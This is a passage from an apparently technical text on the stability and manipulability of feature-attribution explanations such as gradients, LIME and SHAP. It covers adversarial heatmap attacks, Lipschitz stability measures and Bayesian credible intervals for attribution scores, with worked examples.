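The same problem affects influence functions, which explain a prediction by estimating which training examples, rather than which features, affected it most. Ghorbani's team attacked influence functions on 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers. At ε = 8, only two of the five most influential training images, on average, stayed in the top five.

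### A dog with a cat's heatmap

Moving a heatmap is easier than dictating what it should look like. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, managed the harder task. Given an image x and a target heatmap t, they searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖φ(x′) − t‖² + γ × ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

Here f returns the network's output for every class, and γ sets how strongly the search penalizes changes to those outputs. This is stricter than requiring the same label, because every class probability has to stay close to its original value.

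For each of six attribution methods, researchers drew 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one photograph in each pair until its heatmap resembled the other's. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals. The classifier, VGG16, never changed its label, and the median change in its outputs was around 0.001. In one example, a photograph of a dog produced the heatmap of a cat. In another, the heatmap displayed a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated. Three other network architectures gave comparable results.

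The six methods were the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and PatternAttribution. Neither the constant shift nor the checkerboard of Kindermans and colleagues had changed the explanations from three of them (the gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution). Input invariance evidently does not prevent a method from giving nearly identical inputs different explanations.

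An attack like this takes hundreds of steps and full access to the network, so we can't infer much from it about what happens by accident. But it matters whenever someone has a motive to make a decision look better justified than it was.

### How a small step can turn the gradient

Why is any of this possible? Both teams point to curvature. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the model, which records how fast each component of the gradient changes as each feature changes. For a small step δ,

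∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ H δ

A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient is the same everywhere and no attack can move it. Ghorbani and colleagues next consider a single neuron, f(x) = g(w · x), where w is a list of weights and g is a curved function. Each gradient score then changes, relative to its original size, by

(w · δ) × g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

An attacker makes w · δ as large as possible by moving every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n weights of equal size whose squares add up to 1, this gives ε√n. √n is about 55 for the 3,072 colour values in an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and w · δ is typically about ε, regardless of n. This partly explains why attacks do so much more damage than noise of the same size, and it is consistent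 with the team's finding that CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet ones.

The single neuron leaves out the most important part, though. The expression above is the same for every feature, so all the scores grow or shrink together. The ranking survives, and after the division by the total that Ghorbani's team applied to their maps, nothing has changed at all. A heatmap can change shape only if at least two neurons are involved:

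f(x) = Σ vⱼ g(wⱼ · x), with gradient Σ vⱼ g′(wⱼ · x) wⱼ

The gradient is now a mixture of patterns wⱼ, and the share of each depends on how steeply its neuron responds at x. A small step that deactivates one neuron and activates another can replace one pattern with another. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a two-layer network of this kind, assuming for simplicity that its patterns are at right angles to each other. They showed that the step that changes the gradient most is generally not the one that changes the output most. An attacker can therefore change the explanation without changing the prediction.

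Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same thing geometrically. Picture the inputs that share one output value as a contour line on a map. The gradient points straight across the contour. Someone who walks along the contour never changes the output, and the gradient turns only where the contour bends. If p and q are two points on it, and n(p) is the gradient at p rescaled to length 1, then

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q) ≤ β × C × d(p, q)

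where λ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path from p to q along the contour, and C depends on the network's weights. The number β describes the network's activation function, softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)). As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU, the function max(0, z) that most image classifiers of the time used. With ReLU the contours have corners, the curvature at a corner is infinite, and the bound no longer limits anything.

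The gradient can also turn a lot between two images that are close in pixel terms if they are far apart along a winding contour. Dombrowski's team proved the theorem only for the gradient, but based on their experiments, they expect a similar result for the other methods.

A function with two features shows a corner at close range:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), at (1.00, 0.99) and at (0.99, 1.00)

The output is 1.00 at both points. The contour through them runs up the line x₁ = 1 to the corner at (1, 1), then turns left along x₂ = 1. The gradient is (1, 0) on the first stretch and (0, 1) on the second.

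A network can compute this function as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Replacing ReLU with softplus rounds off the corner. With β = 100 the two gradients are about (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73), and with β = 1 they are almost identical, at (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025). But the steadier gradients at β = 1 are those of a different function, whose output at both points is 1.69 instead of 1.00.

### A ratio for any method

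Rank correlations and overlaps do not take account of how far the input moved. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a measure that does. Their argument is that an explanation is valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant there, so similar inputs should get similar explanations. They borrowed the idea of Lipschitz continuity from calculus, which limits how fast a function may change, and applied it to the attribution:

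L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

A local Lipschitz estimate of 0 means that the attribution does not change at all for nearby inputs. No single value is right in every case, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the estimate to compare methods.

In the example with max(x₁, x₂), each gradient score changes by 1 and each feature by 0.01, so the ratio of the change in the gradient to the change in the input is 100. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. At (1.00, 0.99) with a zero baseline, adding x₁ first raises the output by 1.00, and adding x₂ after it raises the output by 0. Adding x₂ first raises the output by 0.99, and adding x₁ after it raises the output by 0.01. The averages are 0.505 for x₁ and 0.495 for x₂.

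| Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) | 100 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 |

The ranking flips in all three rows. A user shown only the top feature would see the same reversal from Shapley values as from the gradient, even though the two methods' Lipschitz estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. A user who sees the scores could tell that 0.505 against 0.495 is a near tie.

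Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation, and LIME and several other methods provide no gradient to guide the search. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the ratios found so far to pick the next input to try. They set r = 0.1 and allowed 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run. For categorical records, where a tiny change has no meaning, they took the maximum over pairs of real records instead.

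| Data | Model | Attribution methods | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points with two features | linear classifier; small neural network | LIME, SHAP | neighbouring points |
| Standard tabular datasets, such as Boston house prices | random forest | LIME, SHAP | search, 40 evaluations |
| COMPAS, records of criminal defendants | logistic regression | LIME, SHAP | pairs among about 600 test records |
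| MNIST digits | convolutional network | LIME, SHAP and five others | random noise; search |
| ImageNet photographs | ResNet | gradient saliency in the published example | search on a few images |

The other five were the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records how the output changes.

On the synthetic data, LIME and SHAP gave stable scores for the linear classifier, but for the neural network their scores varied considerably between some neighbouring points and often contradicted each other. In the Boston data, the search found pairs of nearly identical records with clearly different attributions. On MNIST, random noise barely changed the predicted probability of the digit, yet the attributions changed considerably, sometimes dramatically for LIME and occlusion. The worst-case search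 found instability in every method, most of all in LIME. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods that only query the model are more prone to instability than gradient-based methods.

Their most striking example is a photograph of a dog, which ResNet, a deep image classifier, labelled a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308. The search found a version that looks much the same and gets the same label with probability 0.7307, but the two gradient saliency maps are remarkably different. This is a single example because photographs of that size made the search too slow to repeat over a whole dataset.

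### What a large ratio can mean

The finding that LIME and SHAP are less stable than gradient methods is more doubtful than the others, because several factors other than unstable explanations can inflate the ratio.

LIME draws new random copies every time it runs. Suppose the explanations from two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.02. If the search compares inputs that are 0.001 apart, the noise alone contributes a ratio of 20, and at a distance of 0.0001 it contributes 200. A search for the maximum ratio will therefore tend to pick pairs that are very close together. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) call LIME unstable by design for this reason, and they left it out of their tests. An experimenter can measure the noise by rerunning LIME on an unchanged input, as Patel did with the census records, but the ratio does not correct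 for it.

By default, LIME sorts the features of tabular data into quartiles. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out that, even without noise, two inputs on either side of a quartile boundary can receive completely different explanations, however close they are and however smooth the model is. Two inputs in the same quartiles receive the same explanation even if they are far apart.

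The random forests are a different matter, because there the model itself jumps. A decision tree compares features with thresholds, so the forest's output is constant between thresholds and changes abruptly at each one. Any method with completeness and a fixed baseline has to follow, since its scores must add up to the new total. With n features, the list of scores must move by at least

|f(x) − f(x′)| / √n

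If crossing a threshold changes the predicted probability by 0.02, and the model has four features, the attribution scores move by at least 0.01. If the two inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio of the change in scores to the distance between inputs is at least 10, even when the attribution contains no error. The formula that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola maximised does not require the prediction to stay the same.

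A random forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Using it as the explanation would avoid these jumps and score perfectly for stability in most places, but it wouldn't show which features influenced the prediction.

For ReLU networks, the ratio partly measures how close an input is to a crease. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1.00, 0.99), the worst ratio is about 200, because the gradient switches just beyond (0.995, 0.995), which is half as far away as (0.99, 1.00). At (1.00, 0.50), the ratio is 0 because there is no crease within 0.1. The function is the same in both cases, and its gradient is correct at both points.

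Comparisons between methods also depend on the size of their attributions. Multiplying a model's output by ten multiplies all its attributions by ten. The ratio of the change in attributions to the change in input also grows tenfold, although the explanation is no less stable. Gradients and Shapley values likewise differ in size for reasons unrelated to stability.

Finally, the estimate measures the largest change in a neighbourhood, and such a change may be rare. Vascotto and colleagues propose an average over neighbours generated to resemble real records. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, which makes datasets and methods easier to compare. An average suits a bank that wants to know how far it can rely on its explanations day to day, but the maximum is more informative if an applicant might be choosing the inputs carefully.

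### Is the method or the model at fault?

After setting aside noise and quartiles, the remaining hard cases are functions like max(x₁, x₂), where the output stays the same between two nearby points but the gradient switches from one variable to the other. As in the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), the gradient is correct at both points. A method meant to measure local sensitivity would be wrong at one of them if it returned the same scores at both.

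Ghorbani and colleagues concede this. They write that saliency maps correctly capture the network's sensitivity at each of the two inputs and differ because the network is fragile, so they do not regard the interpretation methods as broken. Dombrowski's team likewise blames the curvature of the network's decision function.

The gradient is therefore accurate, but not necessarily useful. A doctor who looks at a heatmap of a scan wants to know which region led to the diagnosis, but the gradient only measures how sensitive the output is to infinitesimal changes at one exact set of pixel values. If noise too faint to see moves the highlighted region, she would have done better without the heatmap, even though both versions were accurate.

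Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object and partly on background noise, where the noise it relies on varies from image to image. An engineer debugging the classifier needs to see the noise in the attribution, because it affected the output. Someone who wants to understand the subject matter as well as the model needs to see what the model uses consistently. They suggest that an explanation for this second purpose may have to be more stable than the model itself.

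The drawback of that last suggestion is that an explanation more stable than the model must leave out some of what the model does. Scores of (0.5, 0.5) at both points would fairly summarise max(x₁, x₂) in that neighbourhood, where either feature might be larger, but they would not show which feature determines the output at each point. Users could accept that omission if they were told about it.

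Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, tried to build the distinction into the measurement. They object that the earlier ratio implicitly assumes a model which behaves alike on similar inputs. In their toy example, a two-layer network gives nearby points the same label, yet its internal activations for some of them look like those of the opposite class. They argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour does. So they divide the change in the attribution by a change in the model:

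max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(change, c), over nearby x′ with the same predicted class

The numerator is a proportional change, calculated feature by feature, which removes the problem of scale. The small constant c prevents division by zero. "Change" can be the proportional change in the input or in the network's internal activations, or the change in its raw output score. The measures are called relative input, representation and output stability, although high values mean instability.

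The versions of relative stability can differ on whether the model or the attribution method is responsible for a change in the explanation. For positive inputs, the two-neuron network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) computes max(x₁, x₂). Between (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), its first neuron drops from 0.01 to 0, a change of 100%. Relative representation stability divides by the change in the neurons, so it penalizes an attribution less for changing with them. Relative output stability divides by c because the output doesn't change, and so rates the same attribution as extremely unstable. The numerator is also undefined when a score starts at 0, as the gradient's score for x₂ does here, because such a score has no proportional change.

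Agarwal's team applied the measures to datasets of credit applicants, criminal defendants and census respondents, using 100 test records from each and 50 slightly altered copies of each record. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on average, by 12.7%, when the denominator was the change in activations or output. This is expected, because averaging over noisy copies evens out gradients that flip at a crease.

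### What a smooth model guarantees

If the model is at least partly responsible, then a smoother model should have steadier attributions. For Shapley values, Khan and colleagues proved that it does. Suppose that the model is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. With n features and straight-line distance, the exact Shapley values satisfy

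‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2 × √n × L × ‖x − x′‖

The proof uses the fact that a feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two model outputs, one with the feature present and one with it absent. Replacing x with x′ changes each output by at most L times the distance between them, because switching the same features to a shared baseline cannot move the two inputs farther apart. The difference between the two outputs therefore changes by at most 2L times that distance. The weights add up to 1, so the same bound holds for the Shapley value, and combining the bounds for all n features introduces the factor √n.

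For max(x₁, x₂), L is 1 and n is 2, so the bound is about 2.8, while the ratio in the example is 1. With 100 features, the bound is 20L. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound could be tighter.

This guarantee does not extend to the gradient. The slope of max(x₁, x₂) never exceeds 1, yet its gradient and integrated gradients both have a ratio of 100. Keeping the gradient steady requires limiting how fast the slope changes, which is the curvature in Dombrowski's theorem. People use "smooth" to mean either a limited slope or limited curvature, but training a network for one does not necessarily secure the other.

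A neural network may be smooth in most places and steep in a few, so Khan and colleagues also work with probabilities. They ask how often two nearby inputs drawn from the data satisfy the Lipschitz condition, and how often their explanations then stay close. For SHAP, this version needs an additional assumption about the copies with features removed, because they fall outside the data and a model that is smooth on real records could behave quite differently on them.

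Khan's team trained the same four-layer network with no limit, a loose limit and a tight limit on its Lipschitz constant. Tighter limits made the explanations more stable for SHAP and for two other methods that work by removing features. This agrees with the theory, but some of the improvement may come only from a smaller output scale. Dividing a model's output by ten also divides its slope and Shapley values by ten. Its explanations then change a tenth as much but rank the features exactly as before.

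### Stable scores can still mislead

A method that returned the same scores for every input would have a Lipschitz estimate of 0. Nobody would propose such a method, so this example leaves open whether stability is better evidence of correctness for methods that people use.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, argue that it isn't. They begin with a model that has two features, each equal to 0 or 1. One member of their family of examples has these outputs:

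| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction to explain is the output of 1 at (1, 1). When x₁ = 1, the output is 1 for any value of x₂, so x₁ alone determines the prediction. Changing x₁ to 0 would change the output to 1.5.

Now calculate the SHAP scores, treating an absent feature as equally likely to be 0 or 1. With neither feature known, the expected output is 0.75. It is 1 if only x₁ is known, 1.25 if only x₂ is known, and 1 if both are. The scores are

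φ₁ = ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0
φ₂ = ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

The feature that settles the prediction gets nothing, and the feature that makes no difference to it gets all the credit.

This small model is discontinuous, but Létoffé and colleagues also built a Lipschitz-continuous one. Its two features range from 0 to 2, and its output is always 1 when x₁ = 1. They chose its shape so that the four expected outputs, and therefore the scores, match those of the small model. Khan's argument carries over to this way of treating absent features, because averaging over their possible values cannot increase the difference between two inputs' outputs. The scores are therefore stable in the sense that the theorem guarantees, but they still point to the wrong feature. Létoffé's team also shows how to make such models differentiable any chosen number of times, so making the model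 smoother does not solve the problem.

A defender of SHAP could reasonably argue that the score measures how learning a feature's value changes the expected output, not whether changing the feature would change the prediction. If x₂ is unknown, learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected output by 0.25. If x₂ is known to be 1, learning the same thing lowers it by 0.25, so the two effects cancel and x₁ scores zero. This defense is sound, but Létoffé and colleagues are worried about the people who read the scores. An applicant who saw φ₁ = 0 would reasonably conclude that x₁ was irrelevant to her case, and she would then try to change the outcome by altering x₂, which cannot affect it.

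It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. Létoffé's team proved that an unlimited number of such models exist, but this doesn't show that trained models tend to be among them, and the team designed its examples so that the contributions cancel exactly. Partial cancellation seems much more likely to occur by chance. It would give an important feature a small score rather than zero, and a stability test would not detect it.

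## Slack and colleagues: explanations that change when the calculation is repeated

The experiments so far changed an input or its encoding, but LIME and KernelSHAP can give different scores even when a user repeats the same calculation. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast cancer dataset, explaining the same random forest each time and keeping the top five features. Only three features consistently made the list, and their order varied. Explanations were less consistent for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 features. For two patients, pairs of runs agreed on the most important feature only 37% and 31% of the time.

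In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) proposed attaching an interval to every score, so a user can see from a single run how much the score would vary if the calculation were repeated.

### Where the randomness comes from

Each run of LIME or KernelSHAP fits its regression to a new random sample of altered copies. The scores vary because no linear function matches the model's output on every copy, so the best fit depends on which copies the run drew. This is why LIME could return (0, 6) or (6, 0) for the worker's pay, depending on which copy was missing. The model adds no noise, since it always returns the same output for the same copy. If its output were exactly additive in the features, the sample would hardly matter. *Shapley Values* (2025) notes that KernelSHAP's estimate is then exact once the sample contains enough different combinations of features.

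LIME's weights make its explanations less stable for images. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) considered an image with 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, which they give as the default. A copy with one patch missing gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy with half its patches missing gets about 10⁻⁷⁰. Random copies typically lack about half their patches. Only about one in 50,000 lacks exactly one, so a run of 16,384 copies usually contains none of those. LIME also includes a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, and with such tiny weights the penalty dominates. In one of their examples, two runs of 16,384 copies had a Jaccard index (the number of features two lists share, divided by the number that appear in either) below 0.4. They propose drawing copies in proportion to their weights and then counting them equally. As the number of copies grows, this method converges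 to the same result as LIME, but it needs far fewer copies to get close.

*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that the coefficients of LIME without the penalty settle around fixed values as the sample grows. But the theorem requires a sample size that grows with the seventh power of the number of patches, so doubling the patches multiplies it by at least 128. A smaller sample may be enough in practice.

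KernelSHAP has a second source of randomness because it fills in absent features from a set of background records, which users often draw at random. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) points out that the variance is zero once a program has evaluated every combination of features, but this assumes that each combination has a fixed value.

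Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained each prediction five times, each time with a new background of 100 records, a number common in the official SHAP tutorials. For a neural network trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. KernelSHAP could evaluate up to 1,024 combinations of features, which covers every combination of the dataset's ten features, so the changing background records are the likely cause. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature kept its place in about 96% to 97% of runs.

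Those changes in rank were easy to miss because a tiny change in scores can reorder features whose scores are similar. When Hwang's team measured the straight-line distance between lists of scores, almost none of the comparisons exceeded the random reference level the team had set. The team also found unstable rankings for predictions that the model made with high confidence.

### Getting two features in the right order

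Suppose that a very long run of LIME would give an applicant's income a score of 0.30 and her debts a score of 0.27. A run of ordinary length adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between the scores then averages 0.03, with a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071. The probability that debts come out ahead is

Φ(−0.03 / 0.071) ≈ 0.34

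where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A third of runs put the two features in the wrong order. Two runs contradict each other even more often, about 45% of the time, because either one can be the wrong one.

For the order to be right in 95% of runs, the standard deviation of the difference must fall to 0.03 / 1.645 ≈ 0.018, which is 3.9 times smaller than before. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so this takes 3.9² ≈ 15 times as many copies, or 15,000 instead of 1,000. If the true gap were 0.003, it would take 1.5 million.

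Zhou's team built this kind of calculation into LIME. Their version, S-LIME, adds features to the explanation one at a time. Before each addition, it tests whether the leading candidate's advantage over the runner-up is large compared with the noise. If not, it estimates the sample size it needs and starts again:

n′ = n × (Z_α / Z_p)²

Here n is the current sample size, Z_p is the advantage divided by its standard deviation, and Z_α is the required value, such as 1.645. The standard deviation in Z_p allows for noise in both the current run and a future one, so the rule would require 30 times as many copies in the example instead of 15. With up to 100,000 copies, S-LIME ranked the same feature first in every run for both sepsis patients. It needs a cap because it would otherwise sample forever when two features have equal effects.

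### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack and colleagues treat the scores as unknown quantities and calculate a probability distribution for them. Their model of each altered copy is

f(z) = φ · z + ε, with ε ~ Normal(0, τ² / π(z))

where z is a list of ones and zeros showing which features are switched on, φ is the list of scores, and π(z) is the weight that LIME or KernelSHAP gives the copy. The error ε is the gap between the linear function and the model's output. Dividing the unknown variance τ² by the weight allows larger gaps for distant copies.

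A Bayesian calculation also needs prior distributions, which describe the unknowns before any data arrive. For the scores, Slack's team uses a normal distribution centred on zero with variance τ². For τ² they use a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, with settings so small (10⁻⁶) that it has almost no influence. Now let Z be the matrix whose rows are the N sampled copies, Π the diagonal matrix of their weights, and y the list of the model's outputs. Then

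V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹

φ̂ = V ZᵀΠy

s² = [ (y − Zφ̂)ᵀ Π (y − Zφ̂) + φ̂ᵀφ̂ ] / N

and each score φᵢ follows a Student's t distribution centred on φ̂ᵢ. With more than a few dozen copies, the 95% credible interval, which contains the score with 95% probability under the model, is close to

φ̂ᵢ ± 1.96 × √(Vᵢᵢ s²)

The centre φ̂ᵢ is the score that LIME or KernelSHAP would return from the same copies. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP therefore add intervals without changing the scores, and they need little extra computation because the formulas require no further simulation. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, LIME's scores with 100 copies contradicted its scores with 2,000. The intervals for 100 copies overlapped, so a user would have known that the top feature was still unclear. With 2,000 copies, the intervals no longer overlapped, and being female was the most important feature.

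The calculation also gives a distribution for ε, which measures how badly a linear function fits the model near the input. Slack and colleagues summarise the fit by this distribution's density at zero, which is about 0.4/s for large samples. A higher density means a better fit.

The pay example shows the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. If all copies count equally and the regression has a constant term, the best linear fit to x₁ · x₂ gives hours and pay a score of 3 each. The fit misses the true output by 1.5 at each of the four possible copies. At the actual input, for example, it gives $4.50, but the worker earned $6. The standard deviation of each score is about 3/√N, so the 95% interval is 3 ± 0.59 with 100 copies and 3 ± 0.06 with 10,000. The misfit is 1.5 in both cases.

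#### How many more copies to draw, and which

After a first batch of S copies, Slack and colleagues estimate how many more are needed:

G = 4s² / [ π̄ × (W / 1.96)² ] − S

where π̄ is the average weight and W sets the desired precision at the 95% level. The formula assumes that each feature is switched on half the time and that the misfit stays the same as the sample grows. In the pay example, s² is 2.25 and π̄ is 1. For W = 0.1 and a first batch of 200, G is about 3,260. Slack's team calls W the width of the interval, but in the formula it is half the width. An interval with a total width of 0.1 would take about four times as many copies overall.

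The team tested the estimate on images of the digit 4, and the resulting intervals were close to the intended width. The number of additional copies ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision and from 200 to 20,000 at tighter ones, so any fixed sample size would have been larger than necessary for some images and too small for others.

Queries to a large model can be slow, so Slack's team also devised a way to choose them, called focused sampling. The program generates a pool of candidate copies and calculates how uncertain the current linear function is about each one:

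variance at z = (zᵀVz + 1) × s² × N / (N − 2)

It then draws a batch at random, favouring candidates with high variance, queries the model on that batch, and refits. The variance is highest for combinations of features that the sample has covered poorly. On 100 photographs of French bulldogs, the measure of fit settled within a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling, compared with over 1,000 with random sampling. The final scores were practically the same as those from a random sample of 10,000, so favouring uncertain candidates did not noticeably bias the result.

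### How well the intervals performed

Slack and colleagues tested random forests on COMPAS (6,172 defendants) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). They also tested a small convolutional network on MNIST digits and VGG16 on ImageNet photographs, dividing each image into 20 patches. They calculated 95% intervals from 100 copies and checked how often the intervals contained the score from 10,000 copies.

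| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet, four classes | 91.4% to 94.8% | 89.2% to 94.6% |
| MNIST, seven digits | 95.2% to 97.2% | 90.1% to 98.4% |

BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained the long-run score close to 95% of the time. BayesSHAP's were somewhat too narrow on the tabular data, where they missed it in 10% to 12% of cases instead of 5%. The team also reran LIME 1,000 times on invented functions and found that the interval from a single run of BayesLIME captured the spread of the results. The interval was widest for a curved function and a small sample.

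The "true" score in these tests is the score the same method gives with a larger sample. The coverage figures are good evidence that the intervals measure sampling noise, but they don't show whether the larger-sample score describes the model well.

Slack's team also reported that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were on average 53% more stable than LIME and SHAP. That figure comes from the local Lipschitz estimate, which compares neighbouring inputs rather than repeated runs. Only the Bayesian versions used focused sampling in this test. Since the Bayesian scores equal the ordinary ones on the same copies, focused sampling probably accounts for most of the gain. BayesSHAP showed no significant improvement on German Credit.

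Finally, 31 students and researchers tried to identify 15 handwritten digits after the experimenters had hidden the parts that an explanation ranked highest. A good explanation should make the digits harder to identify. People got 30.7% wrong with BayesLIME and 25.7% with LIME (one-tailed p = 0.028). For each image, the experimenters had generated explanations with various sample sizes and kept the best one, judged by the density at zero for BayesLIME and by its own measure of fit for LIME. The study therefore mostly compares two ways of choosing an explanation. It also measures which strokes people need to recognise a digit, and the classifier may rely on different ones.

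### Rankings with a guaranteed error rate

Many users look only at the ranking of features, and an interval for each score doesn't directly show whether that ranking is right. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) test the ranking itself in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*.

The top feature in a run may be there partly by luck. An ordinary test treats that feature as if the analyst had picked it in advance, which makes its lead look too convincing. Goldwasser and Hooker instead calculate how likely such a lead would be if another feature's true score were at least as high, given that this feature ranked first. When the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the lead must exceed 1.96 times its standard deviation at the 5% level, instead of 1.645. In the example of income and debts, this requires 21 times as many copies instead of 15.

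Once the first place passes the test, the procedure tests the second, then the third, and stops at the first failure. The chance that at least one verified place is wrong is at most the level the user chose.

A user can't keep sampling until the test passes, because each repeated test is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the user checks. When StableSHAP cannot separate two features, it discards their samples and draws new ones, with the sample size based on their gap and variance. Features ranked above or below the others by a wide margin need little further computation.

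They tested the methods on neural networks for five tabular datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. They treated the most common ranking over the 50 runs as correct. StableSHAP's error rate stayed within the chosen limit of 10% or 20% on every input. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors but often ran out of samples. In nine of the ten settings that required the exact order of the top five features, it failed to verify the order for at least one input.

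Goldwasser and Hooker also applied the test to finished SHAP explanations. On the German Credit dataset, for more than a quarter of the inputs, they couldn't verify even the top feature at the 5% level. A bank that tells each applicant the main reason for a decision would have to draw more samples in those cases or admit that it doesn't know which reason ranks first.

### What more samples cannot fix

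Repeated sampling brings a score closer to its long-run value, but that value may still describe the model poorly. In the pay example, ten million copies would still give a linear function that misses the worker's earnings by 1.50. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that a linear approximation may not capture a model's behaviour where it is highly non-linear near the input. BayesLIME's error term can indicate this problem, but a user who looks only at the intervals around the scores will miss it.

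In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) object that such intervals also leave out how much the explanation would change for similar inputs. Like Dombrowski's team, they measure distances along a curve rather than in a straight line, here along the model's decision boundary. The more the boundary winds near two similar patients, the less a doctor can learn about one from the explanation for the other, even if neither explanation contains much sampling noise. Their method combines this source of uncertainty with an estimate of sampling noise, such as BayesSHAP's.

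Attribution scores can become more stable because they measure a different quantity. Instead of drawing random background records for KernelSHAP, a user can summarise the training data with a few cluster averages computed by K-Means. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs, so a user who judged the two approaches by repeatability alone would choose K-Means. But the resulting scores are relative to the cluster averages, not to the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features under K-Means differed from the full-data answer by more than the team's threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random background records.

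### Scores that depend on impossible people

LIME and KernelSHAP also query the model about inputs that it would never meet in use. Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, using age and years of employment. The applicant is 50 and has worked for 30 years, and the background record is a 20-year-old who has never worked. KernelSHAP switches the features separately, so it queries the model on these four records:

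| Age | Years employed | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.70 |

Nobody can be 20 and have 30 years of work behind them. The training data contain no such person, so they give the model no reason to return 0.70 rather than any other number. Yet the number enters both Shapley values:

φ(years) = ½ × (0.70 − 0.20) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.50

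φ(age) = ½ × (0.30 − 0.20) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.10

If the model had returned 0.40 for the impossible person, years of employment would have scored 0.35 and age 0.25. The model's estimate for the applicant would still be 0.80. The calculation uses every combination, so it has no sampling noise, and a larger sample would only repeat the same query.

Images have the same problem. Tan and colleagues found that LIME's altered copies of ImageNet photographs are far from the originals. When the images are treated as vectors of pixel values, the distance between copy and original is about 0.7 times the length of the original's vector.

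KernelSHAP could avoid creating impossible people by filling in absent features only with values that fit the others, such as a plausible age for someone with 30 years of employment. But as the earlier example of two identical features showed, this convention can credit a feature that the model ignores. It also requires a good estimate of how the features depend on one another.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, found that LIME and SHAP explanations of a classifier that decided by race alone could fail to rank race first. An explanation that doesn't flag a feature is therefore not evidence that the model ignores it. Credible intervals do not remove this weakness. In the paper on BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, Slack and colleagues write that both methods would probably be vulnerable too if they kept the usual sampling procedures. An auditor who suspects discrimination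 does better to start with the model's decisions, because a table of its decisions for real people, broken down by race, will show whether it decides by race alone.

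## Retrained models with the same accuracy and different explanations

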